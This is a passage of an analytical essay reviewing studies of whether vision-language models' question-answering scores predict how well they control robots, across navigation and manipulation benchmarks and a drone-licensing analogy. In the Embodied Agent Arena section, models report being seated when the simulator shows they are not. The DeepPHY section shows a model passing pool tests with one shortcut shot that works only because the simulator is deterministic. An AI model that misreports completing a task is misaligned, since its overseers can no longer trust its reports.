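Comparing existing models can't show that question-answering skill improves control, because the models differ in many other ways. A more direct test is to train one model on questions and then measure how well it controls a robot. Zhang and colleagues did this with two sizes of Qwen2.5VL and seven kinds of extra training. They then turned each trained model into a controller in the usual way and tested it on Calvin.

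| Extra training | Typical answers | Calvin before | Calvin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPoint (3B) | Coordinates in an image | 3.86 | 3.78 |
| Vica-332k (3B) | Sizes, distances and positions | 3.86 | 3.85 |
| BridgeVQA (3B) | Short sentences comparing objects | 3.86 | 3.77 |
| Robo2VLM (3B) | Multiple choice | 3.86 | 3.76 |
| RoboBrain 2 (7B) | Points, paths and plans | 4.06 | 3.89 |
| Omni-Generation (7B) | Images and depth maps, plus general questions | 4.06 | 3.88 |
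| VQA-Mix (7B) | A mixture, including general questions | 4.06 | 3.98 |

None of the seven improved control, although training raised scores by about 20% on RoboPoint's pointing task, 15% on VSI-Bench with Vica-332k, and 60% on Robo2VLM's own test.

Robo2VLM is the only one of the seven that is clearly multiple choice. Its 667,000 questions come from 176,000 recordings of real robots. In one example, a robot is flipping the switch on an extension cord, and the model must choose which colored arrow shows where the arm will move next. The correct answer is "None of the above". This is about as close to control as a multiple-choice question can get, yet the model that improved 60% on these questions had the largest drop on Calvin of the four 3B models.

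Large gains on the questions brought no visible gain in control, but these results don't show that the questions did harm. With 1,000 sequences per test, the standard error of the difference between two Calvin scores is about 0.08, so the four 3B losses, which range from 0.01 to 0.10, could be chance. The losses of 0.17 and 0.18 for RoboBrain 2 and Omni-Generation are more likely to be real. All seven scores fell, but four were compared with one starting score and three with another, so the pattern could arise if both starting runs scored slightly high by chance.

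One possible explanation is that the models learned less about space than their scores suggest. Brown and colleagues found that training on questions resembling VSI-Bench raised a model's score almost as much without the video as with it. Learning the typical size of a dishwasher, for example, doesn't help a model pick an object off a table. This could explain the result for Vica-332k, but it is less convincing for pointing at a described spot, which is hard to do without visual input.

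The other explanation is that controlling a robot requires different information from the image than answering questions does. A model needs only the rough positions of the red spoon and the robot arm to answer that the spoon is to the left of the arm. To pick up the spoon, it needs the position and angle of the handle relative to the gripper, and it has to update them as the arm moves. Training on question answering does little to make the image encoder preserve those details.

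### Questions about the robot's own scenes

In other experiments, models trained to answer questions have also controlled robots better, particularly when the images came from the robot's own surroundings. For *VLASER*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected about 6 million training examples. Some are general questions about locating objects, spatial relations and planning. Another 2 million concern the robots and simulators used for testing. The answers take many forms, including points, boxes and text, so the experiment doesn't test multiple-choice training alone.

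The training raised the average score of InternVL3-2B, a small VLM, from 15.2 to 45.3 on 12 embodied benchmarks, three of which are simulations rather than question sets. Yang and colleagues then built robot controllers from differently trained versions of the model. The table gives the controllers' average success rates with two robot arms in SimplerEnv, WidowX and Google Robot, and in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots.

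| Question training | WidowX | Google Robot, standard scenes | Google Robot, altered scenes | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 64.0% | 54.7% | 55.8% |
| General examples only | 43.2% | 68.7% | 51.3% | 54.5% |
| Own scenes: general questions and planning | 62.6% | 72.9% | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| Own scenes: spatial relations | 60.8% | 72.3% | 54.7% | 61.2% |
| Own scenes: locating objects | 62.0% | 73.6% | 58.3% | 60.7% |
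| Own scenes: all three | 65.1% | 76.2% | 59.0% | 67.5% |

The general examples changed control performance by an average of 0.35 points across the four tests, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' findings. Within WidowX, some changes were larger than the average change. Success rose from 42.9% to 60.8% with the carrot and fell from 57.1% to 35.4% with the eggplant. Technical settings had a far larger effect than the general examples. Changing only how the controller generates and executes movements shifted the untrained model's WidowX average between 21.2% and 41.8%.

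Questions about the robot's own scenes helped much more, by up to 23 points. But for WidowX, questions about planning, spatial relations and locating objects helped almost equally. If spatial skill had caused the improvement, the spatial questions should have helped most. All three sets show the robot's surroundings, so familiarity with the images is a more likely cause, and Yang and colleagues also favor this explanation. It fits the smaller gain of 4.3 points in the altered Google Robot scenes, which look less like the standard ones.

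BridgeVQA is evidence against this explanation. Zhang and colleagues made some of its questions from Calvin's own training scenes, yet the model did no better on Calvin after training on BridgeVQA. This may be because their robot training adjusts the image encoder, so the model adapts to the scenes with or without the questions.

In another experiment that supports this, they trained Qwen3VL-4B to predict a real arm's recorded movements, written as answers to questions, and then turned it into a controller. When the image encoder stayed fixed during the later robot training, this preparation raised SimplerEnv success from 27.6% to 45.7%. When the encoder could adapt, success rose only from 56.3% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. When the preparation changed only the language part of the model, it made essentially no difference in either case.

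The same mechanism may account for the large gains in *VLASER*. *VLASER* describes the robot training stage as training the added action module. If the image encoder was frozen during that stage, it could have adapted to the robot's scenes only during the earlier training on questions. Repeating the experiment with the encoder also trained during the robot stage would show how much of the 23-point gain remains.

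### A robot that has to pick one of three

The effect of familiar scenes is easiest to see in an experiment that requires only trivial knowledge. In *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) put three printed emojis on a table and told a robot arm to touch one that it had not encountered in training. This is in effect a three-option multiple-choice question that the robot answers by moving. Emojis are common in the internet data used to train VLMs but very rare in robot recordings. The VLM's descriptions of such emojis identified the right one out of three 89% of the time.

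After ordinary robot training, the real arm moved to an emoji in all 30 attempts but chose the right one only 11 times, and guessing would get 10. The robot could still reach for things but had lost nearly all use of what the VLM knew, which a question test on the original VLM would not have predicted.

The researchers then mixed questions about emojis into the robot training. Questions about plain emoji images did not help. After training with questions about emojis in the robot's tabletop scene, the arm chose correctly in 26 of 30 attempts. Adjusted for guessing, its success rate rose from 5% to 80%. The two sets of questions differed slightly (the first asked what was in the image, the second asked for all the emojis on the table), but both tested the same simple knowledge, so the improvement came from practice at using that knowledge in the robot's setting.

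This is good evidence that question training can matter for control, at least for choosing the right target. The experiment doesn't show whether it also matters for precise movement, because the movement was easy by design.

### Learning from videos of people

The system with the best control results in this group used no robot scenes in its question-and-answer training. In *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report*, the PhysBrain Team (2026) started with first-person videos of people handling objects. Language models turned each clip into a structured record of the objects, their positions and the action, then wrote free-form questions and answers from it. Training on these raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 43.0 to 45.5 on ERQA, a multiple-choice test about robot scenes, and from 48.5 to 50.2 on PhysBench, which covers physical understanding more broadly.

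The team then adapted the model to several robots. It scored 80.2% on the WidowX tasks in SimplerEnv, one point ahead of the best earlier system in the comparison, and 64.5% on a set of 24 tabletop tasks for a two-handed robot, where the next best system scored 53.8%. In tests on a real arm that had to grasp vegetables, PhysBrain succeeded in 285 of 450 attempts, compared with 212 for π0.5, a well-known robot model trained on the same new demonstrations. On instructions such as collecting all the green vegetables, PhysBrain succeeded in 45 of 100 attempts and π0.5 in 31.

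The one-point lead on WidowX could easily be luck. The leads on the 24 tabletop tasks and in grasping vegetables are too large for that, but all of these results compare whole systems, and PhysBrain also has a new design. One copy of the VLM stays fixed to preserve its general knowledge while another learns to control the robot, and an extra training objective discourages the robot from ignoring its instructions. Either could account for much of the lead, particularly since keeping the VLM fixed preserved much of its knowledge in the emoji experiment. The vegetable test doesn't isolate the effect of what PhysBrain learned before robot training, as the team says it does, because π0.5 differs in both design and earlier training. The small gains on ERQA and PhysBench are another reason for doubt, since Zhang and colleagues saw larger gains on questions with no benefit for control. The team lists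 more systematic tests of the human videos' contribution as future work.

PhysBrain weakens the negative results in one respect, because a skill that makes no difference to a weak controller might still help a strong one. PhysBrain succeeded 96.4% of the time on Libero's long tasks, compared with 43.0% to 55.8% for the nine controllers in *VLM4VLA*. Those controllers were simple by design, using a single image and no joint positions.

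Two changes to the PhysBrain experiment would show what the questions contribute. The first is to put the original Qwen3-VL, without training on the extra questions, into the same new design and train it on the same robot data. The second is to train another copy on the same videos but with questions unrelated to handling objects, such as the color of the wall. If that copy controlled the robot just as well, the benefit would come from the images, and developers would not need to worry about which questions they used.

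## The same models answering questions and acting

The robots in *VLM4VLA* and *RoboBench* learned to move from demonstrations, so their control scores depend on that training as well as on the underlying model. Other researchers give the same unmodified model both questions to answer and tasks to carry out.

### Following directions through a building

*NavBench* (2025) has 3,200 multiple-choice questions about routes through scanned buildings, plus 432 episodes in which the model has to find its own way. Some questions show the views along a route and ask which of five instructions describes it. Others show part of a route and ask which step of the instructions was completed last. The rest ask about single moves, such as which view follows a given action.

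In an episode, the model gets an instruction, the view around it and a list of spots it could go to next. It picks one, the simulator moves it there, and the process repeats. The model succeeds if it ends within 3 m of the target. Acting in this task is also choosing from a list, but each choice determines the next list.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly and of episodes completed. The human scores come from a smaller sample.

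| | Matching instructions | Tracking progress | Single moves | Easy episodes | Medium episodes | Hard episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.3 | 79.0 | 85.0 | 91.7 | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.3 | 42.9 | 65.8 | 67.4 | 41.7 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.3 | 29.9 | 59.0 | 46.5 | 28.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.6 | 31.2 | 47.0 | 41.7 | 22.9 | 10.4 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 67.3 | 23.4 | 11.3 | 25.7 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
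| Random choice | 19.3 | 25.4 | 29.3 | 16.4 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

The paper concludes that comprehension and execution are strongly linked. Across the eight models tested, the average question score and the average success rate have a correlation of 0.84 (0.69 without GPT-4o). But the correlation with success varies by question type, from 0.93 for tracking progress and 0.81 for single moves to −0.03 for matching instructions. InternVL2.5-2B was the best of the eight at matching instructions, yet it did no better than random choice on medium and hard episodes.

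Eight models are too few to make the exact figures reliable, but the pattern makes sense. A model can often match an instruction to a finished route by looking for the landmarks in the instruction, such as a sofa or stairs. All the models did poorly when the wrong instructions contained the right steps in the wrong order. A model that has to find its own way must follow the steps in order and track its progress so that it stops in the right place. Stopping too early or too late was one of four common errors in 100 failed episodes, along with making a bad plan, not following a good one and choosing a spot that didn't exist.

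InternVL2.5-2B scored 11.3% on single moves, which is so far below chance that unreadable answers are the likely cause. Its average question score may therefore be too low. If so, the true link between answering and acting is weaker than 0.84.

### Seeing an object and aiming at it

*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents NativeEmbodied, a test set in a simulated home. The model decides what to do and by how much, for example "rotate left 30 degrees" or "move ahead 0.5 meters", rather than choosing from a list of spots.

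Peng and colleagues first scored four skills separately. For perception, the model lists the objects in view, where they are and what they are on. This is a written answer, so the study doesn't test multiple choice itself. For alignment, the model turns until a crosshair is on a visible object. For navigation, it gets within a meter of a visible object. For planning, it puts an object somewhere, using ready-made commands for getting around. Two of the three whole tasks combine these skills. In search, the model must find an object, approach it and center it in view. In interaction, it must put an object in a given place without the ready-made commands.

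| Model | Perception | Planning | Alignment | Navigation | Search | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.0 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 34.6 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 74.9 | 66.3 | 45.1 | 35.4 | 17.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4V | 78.8 | 62.2 | 6.9 | 55.6 | 3.3 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.8 | 67.4 | 36.4 | 27.8 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.4 | 37.8 | 12.7 | 61.1 | 2.0 | 8.3 |

GPT-4V described scenes more accurately than o4-mini but completed far fewer searches, probably because it could hardly aim. Across all 15 models, perception scores ranged only from 67 to 84, while search success ranged from 0% to 35%.

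Peng and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet help with one skill at a time to find out which skill was holding it back. An accurate written description of everything in view made little difference, but a command that aimed the camera at any visible object helped a lot with search. Being better at answering questions about what is in the picture would therefore have done little to improve this model's searches.

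Reasoning before each action improved perception and planning but worsened alignment and navigation in the two models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a setting that raises question scores will also improve control.

### Ten newer models

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Embodied Agent Arena, the most useful comparison for current models. It combines 660 cases with fixed inputs and 340 interactive ones. Among the fixed cases, the 183 spatial questions answered with a category such as "left" are the closest to multiple choice. The interactive cases cover planning (household chores, navigation and simulated science experiments) and manipulation with simulated robots.

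| Model | Spatial questions | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 84.2% | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 81.2% | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.2% | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.7% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.7% | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 71.3% | 44.6% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.3% | 31.2% | 20.9% |
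| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60.0% | 19.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 56.8% | 19.1% | 11.0% |

The spatial scores correlate with planning at 0.80 and with manipulation at 0.64. With only ten models, the 95% intervals are wide (0.35 to 0.95 and 0.01 to 0.90), but the correlations are decent evidence that the questions measure something relevant. The three models with the lowest spatial scores were also the three worst planners.

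The questions are much less helpful for choosing between good models. The top five models score within 8 points of each other on the spatial questions, but their planning scores range from 37% to 80% and their manipulation scores from 9% to 48%. A developer who chose Qwen 3.8 Max over Claude Opus 5.5 for its slightly higher spatial score would get a robot that completes a fifth as many manipulation tasks.

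Some of Qwen 3.8 Max's failures had little to do with spatial reasoning. In Calvin, the simulator with five tasks in a row, the models control the arm by writing code. Qwen 3.8 Max's code failed in 103 of 200 rounds, 95 of them because of syntax errors. These failures are similar to answers that can't be parsed on a multiple-choice test, but they also use up one of the robot's turns.

Working code was not enough, though. Across the ten models, 65 Calvin episodes contained a code error, and in 62 of them the model later ran code without one. Only three of those 62 ended in success. Huang and colleagues traced what else went wrong:

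- In one household task, DeepSeek washed a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub. The task required the basin of the tub, which the simulator treats as a separate place. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then picked the soap up again and moved it.
- In another task, DeepSeek brought the gripper to within 2.8 mm of its intended position above a ball but never got hold of the ball.
- None of the ten models completed any of the eight tasks that required sitting down. In one of them, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek both approached a couch, gave the command to sit, declared themselves seated and stopped. The simulator's check showed that they were not.

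### What acting requires beyond answering

A robot has to find for itself the kind of facts that the braking drone question supplies. *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters by having models control both a simulated robot and its camera. The models specify each movement in millimeters and degrees, and they receive no object coordinates. The best of the 12 models, Qwen3.8-max, succeeded in 53.9% of episodes across 14 kinds of task.

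Zhang and colleagues then gave four of the models five fixed views at every step instead of a movable camera. Success fell for all four. Qwen3.8-max's success rate fell from 57.5% to 27.9%, and its rate at placing a cube in a bowl fell from 85% to 5%. The fixed views covered more of the scene at once, but the models couldn't move the camera in for a closer look. It is unclear whether the drop came from the missing close-ups or from trouble combining five images. Either way, a question with supplied images doesn't test whether a model can choose its own views.

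Three people also watched recordings of one run for each model and assessed what it got right. By their assessment, Qwen3.8-max located the target in every episode and correctly judged the robot's position relative to the object in 78.9%, so recognizing the target was probably not the problem. These figures are viewers' assessments rather than scores on a question test, however, and someone who has just watched the gripper miss may be more inclined to mark the spatial judgment as wrong.

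Acting also means producing a solution instead of recognizing one. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on six physics simulators and games. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet had to move a jointed arm to a green object by setting the arm's motors. It correctly described how the arm should swing right and extend toward the object, but its motor settings didn't do that. On the fifth attempt, it reworded the description and gave the same settings. The model would probably have answered correctly if a question had asked which way the arm should move.

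Choosing from a long list of possible actions can be almost as hard as acting without a list. In puzzles where the model drops a ball into a scene to set off a chain of collisions, Xu and colleagues limited the choice to 25 positions and 5 sizes, which gives 125 options, none designed to look right or wrong. Even the most advanced models generally solved fewer than 4% of the puzzles on the first attempt, and the best result after ten attempts was 23.1%.

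Multiple-choice questions can also tolerate larger errors than physical tasks. If a question offers 20, 40, 60 and 80 cm as possible distances, an estimate that is off by 8 cm still leads to the right answer. Plugging in a charger, one of the Arena tasks, requires an accuracy of 5 mm and about 11 degrees. Claude Opus 5.5 could pick up a cube, stack cubes and place a ball, but it failed to plug in the charger.

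Some physical tasks also have deadlines. In RoboColiseum, a robot simulation described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an instruction-following task took an average of 32.5 minutes and 16.7 planning decisions, or about two minutes per decision. That is far too slow for a drone in flight but matters less for a robot tidying blocks, because the blocks don't move on their own.

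Acting can also be an easier test than answering questions, because several courses of action may succeed, while a multiple-choice question has only one correct answer. *α³-Bench* (2026) runs drone missions as conversations in which a model makes decisions and calls software tools over a simulated 6G network. Several models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for both mission outcome and safety. On PhysAI-Bench, where the correct answer is another agent's action, the best score was 52%. The two benchmarks use different tasks and models, so the comparison is rough. The high mission scores also depended on conditions, and when the network got worse, the scores for coping with it fell by up to 30–40%.

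### Compounding errors and repairs

A robot that turns the wrong way has to continue from the wrong place. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step must be right, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

To complete 90% of such tasks, the model would need to get 99.5% of the steps right. Scores of 95% and 99.5% both look excellent on a question-answering test.

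In a shorter example from VABench, the robot must put five objects in a basket. Qwen3.8-max placed 61 of 100 objects correctly over 20 episodes but never completed an episode. If the placements were independent, it would place all five 0.61⁵ ≈ 8% of the time, so it would be expected to complete fewer than two episodes in 20. Completing none is therefore unsurprising, even without a special weakness at long tasks.

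However, multiplying in this way assumes that every mistake is final. A robot that observes the result of its action can often try again. If the model errs on a fraction e of the steps and repairs a fraction r of its errors, its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

With an error rate of e = 0.05 per step and n = 20 steps, repairing half the errors raises the chance of success from 36% to 60%, and repairing four out of five raises it to 82%. On a long task, the ability to repair errors can matter more than a few extra points of accuracy.

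The calculation can also be too pessimistic because errors cluster. If a model gets every step wrong in 5% of buildings and every step right in the others, it averages 95% per step and also completes 95% of the tasks.

Models correct some of their own errors, and feedback helps them do so. Among the recordings of Qwen3.8-max that contained visible errors, annotators found that the model noticed the error in 73.6% and corrected it during the action in 46.7%. In RoboColiseum, removing reports of how far each movement had missed its target lowered success at following instructions from 90% to 80% and more than doubled the number of planning decisions. GPT-6 Astra solved all four block-placing layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but only two without one. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

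Models can repair some errors, but doing so takes time. In one Calvin sequence, DeepSeek lost a block while carrying it and had to fetch it again. It completed all five goals in 37 of its 40 allowed rounds, while Claude Opus 5.5 needed 18. With a limit of 30 rounds, DeepSeek would have run out before finishing. Other errors can't be repaired at all, such as a drone failing to brake before it hits the wall.

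Question tests rarely measure any of this. A model's second answer can also be worse than its first. When Huang and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 27B review its answers to 18 spatial questions, it corrected one wrong answer and changed two right ones to wrong. The review gave the model no new evidence, whereas a model that acts can see a block fall, so the ability to repair mistakes needs its own test.

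### Robot control in late 2026

Language models are improving quickly at controlling robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested models on controlling a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced every task five times and could keep only its own notes and code. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. Artificial Analysis reported that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 episodes. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, and probably larger for other tasks.

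Results on real hardware are lower but rising. The robotics company XDOF had models control a pair of robot arms in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On the five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months.

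These results are evidence against the view that language models can only talk about the physical world. They don't establish how well question-answering scores predict control, because none of the three tests compares the two. At the current pace of progress, any observed relationship between them may also be out of date within months.

### The argument from licensing exams

Governments already let people operate machines based partly on multiple-choice exams. In the United States, a newcomer who wants to fly a small drone commercially must score at least 70% on a 60-question exam, but doesn't have to show an examiner that they can fly. It may therefore seem unfair to require more than an exam from a model.

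The 70% pass mark isn't especially high, since with three options per question it is equivalent to 55% after adjusting for guessing. The exam covers what an ordinary adult is unlikely to know already, such as airspace rules, weather and how loading affects a drone. It doesn't test whether the candidate can see a tree, tell left from right or notice that the drone is drifting, because nearly everyone who takes it can already do these things.

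In people, those untested abilities come with a good written score, but in models they can't be taken for granted and need testing too. An adult who can describe how to sit on a couch can almost always do it, whereas ten leading models failed all eight sitting tasks in the Arena. In *NavBench*, people did well on both the questions and the episodes. InternVL2.5-2B matched two thirds of the instructions to their routes but navigated about as well as random choice.

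The exam also relies on how the candidate behaves afterward. A new pilot can practice in an empty field, will usually stop when confused, and can be fined or lose the certificate. A model may not improve with practice unless its developer gives it a way to keep what it learns, and it may continue confidently after an error, like the models that reported being seated. A misunderstood rule that would affect only one human pilot's flights could also affect thousands of drones if they all run the same model.

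Even for people, the exam is only part of the safety system. The rules limit the weight of small drones and normally require the pilot to keep them low and within sight, and most drones stabilize themselves. These limits reduce the harm a bad pilot can do, so regulators can accept pilots whose flying skills are untested. The stakes are higher for airplanes, so their pilots must pass a written exam, complete many hours of training and then fly with an examiner on board.

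The licensing comparison therefore supports using multiple-choice tests to check a model's knowledge of rules and procedures. It also supports adding a flight test for a model that will fly, since the written exam doesn't measure the skills needed to control an airplane. The case is different for a model that only advises a licensed pilot, because the pilot still does the seeing and steering.

### Why tests of acting also need scrutiny

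A test in which the model acts can have shortcuts, just as a question can. In *DeepPHY*, GPT-4o-mini won 100% of its pool games, the same as the human player, while random play won 48%. The model's only strategy was to hit the ball as hard as possible along the most direct path to a pocket. The simulator always produced the same result from the same shot, so a shot that worked once worked every time. On a real table, small differences in aim would have exposed the weakness of this strategy.

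Simulators also leave out difficulties that real robots face. In VABench, the scene doesn't change while the model decides what to do, so a slow model isn't penalized. Contact, friction and soft materials are hard to simulate accurately, so a robot that grips well in simulation may drop things in reality. In *NavBench*'s trial with a real robot, GPT-4o completed 6 of 10 trips and Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 4. *NavBench* presents this as evidence that its simulator results reliably reflect real performance, but a difference of two trips could easily be luck.

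The software around the model can matter as much as the model. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with several ways of controlling the same kinds of robot, from direct motor commands to high-level instructions. A model that does well with "walk to the door" may fail when it has to move each leg. Scores from tests with different interfaces therefore aren't comparable, even if the tests use the same robot.

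Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest average of 12 models in VABench but the lowest manipulation score of ten models in the Arena. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, the sets of models they compare, and how models control the robot. VABench accepts movements in millimeters and degrees, while many Arena tasks require working code, so neither score measures only the model's ability to control a robot.

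A short summary of the task can change how well a model acts. Before acting in VABench, each model watches a demonstration video and writes itself a summary of the procedure. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the summary written by Qwen3.8-max, its success rate on three tasks fell from 73.3% to 21.7%. With the summary written by Claude Opus 5, it rose slightly to 76.7%. The 52-point drop is larger than most of the differences between models that such tests are supposed to measure.

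Finally, acting takes time, so the number of trials is usually small. Huang and colleagues ran each manipulation task once per model, so a score near 45% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.8% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 44.0%, but the order reverses if each of the 13 task collections gets equal weight, with Claude at 44.5% and Gemini at 47.4%. The execution limits also varied between batches of tests. A developer choosing between these two models would learn more from 50 trials of the intended job than from either average.
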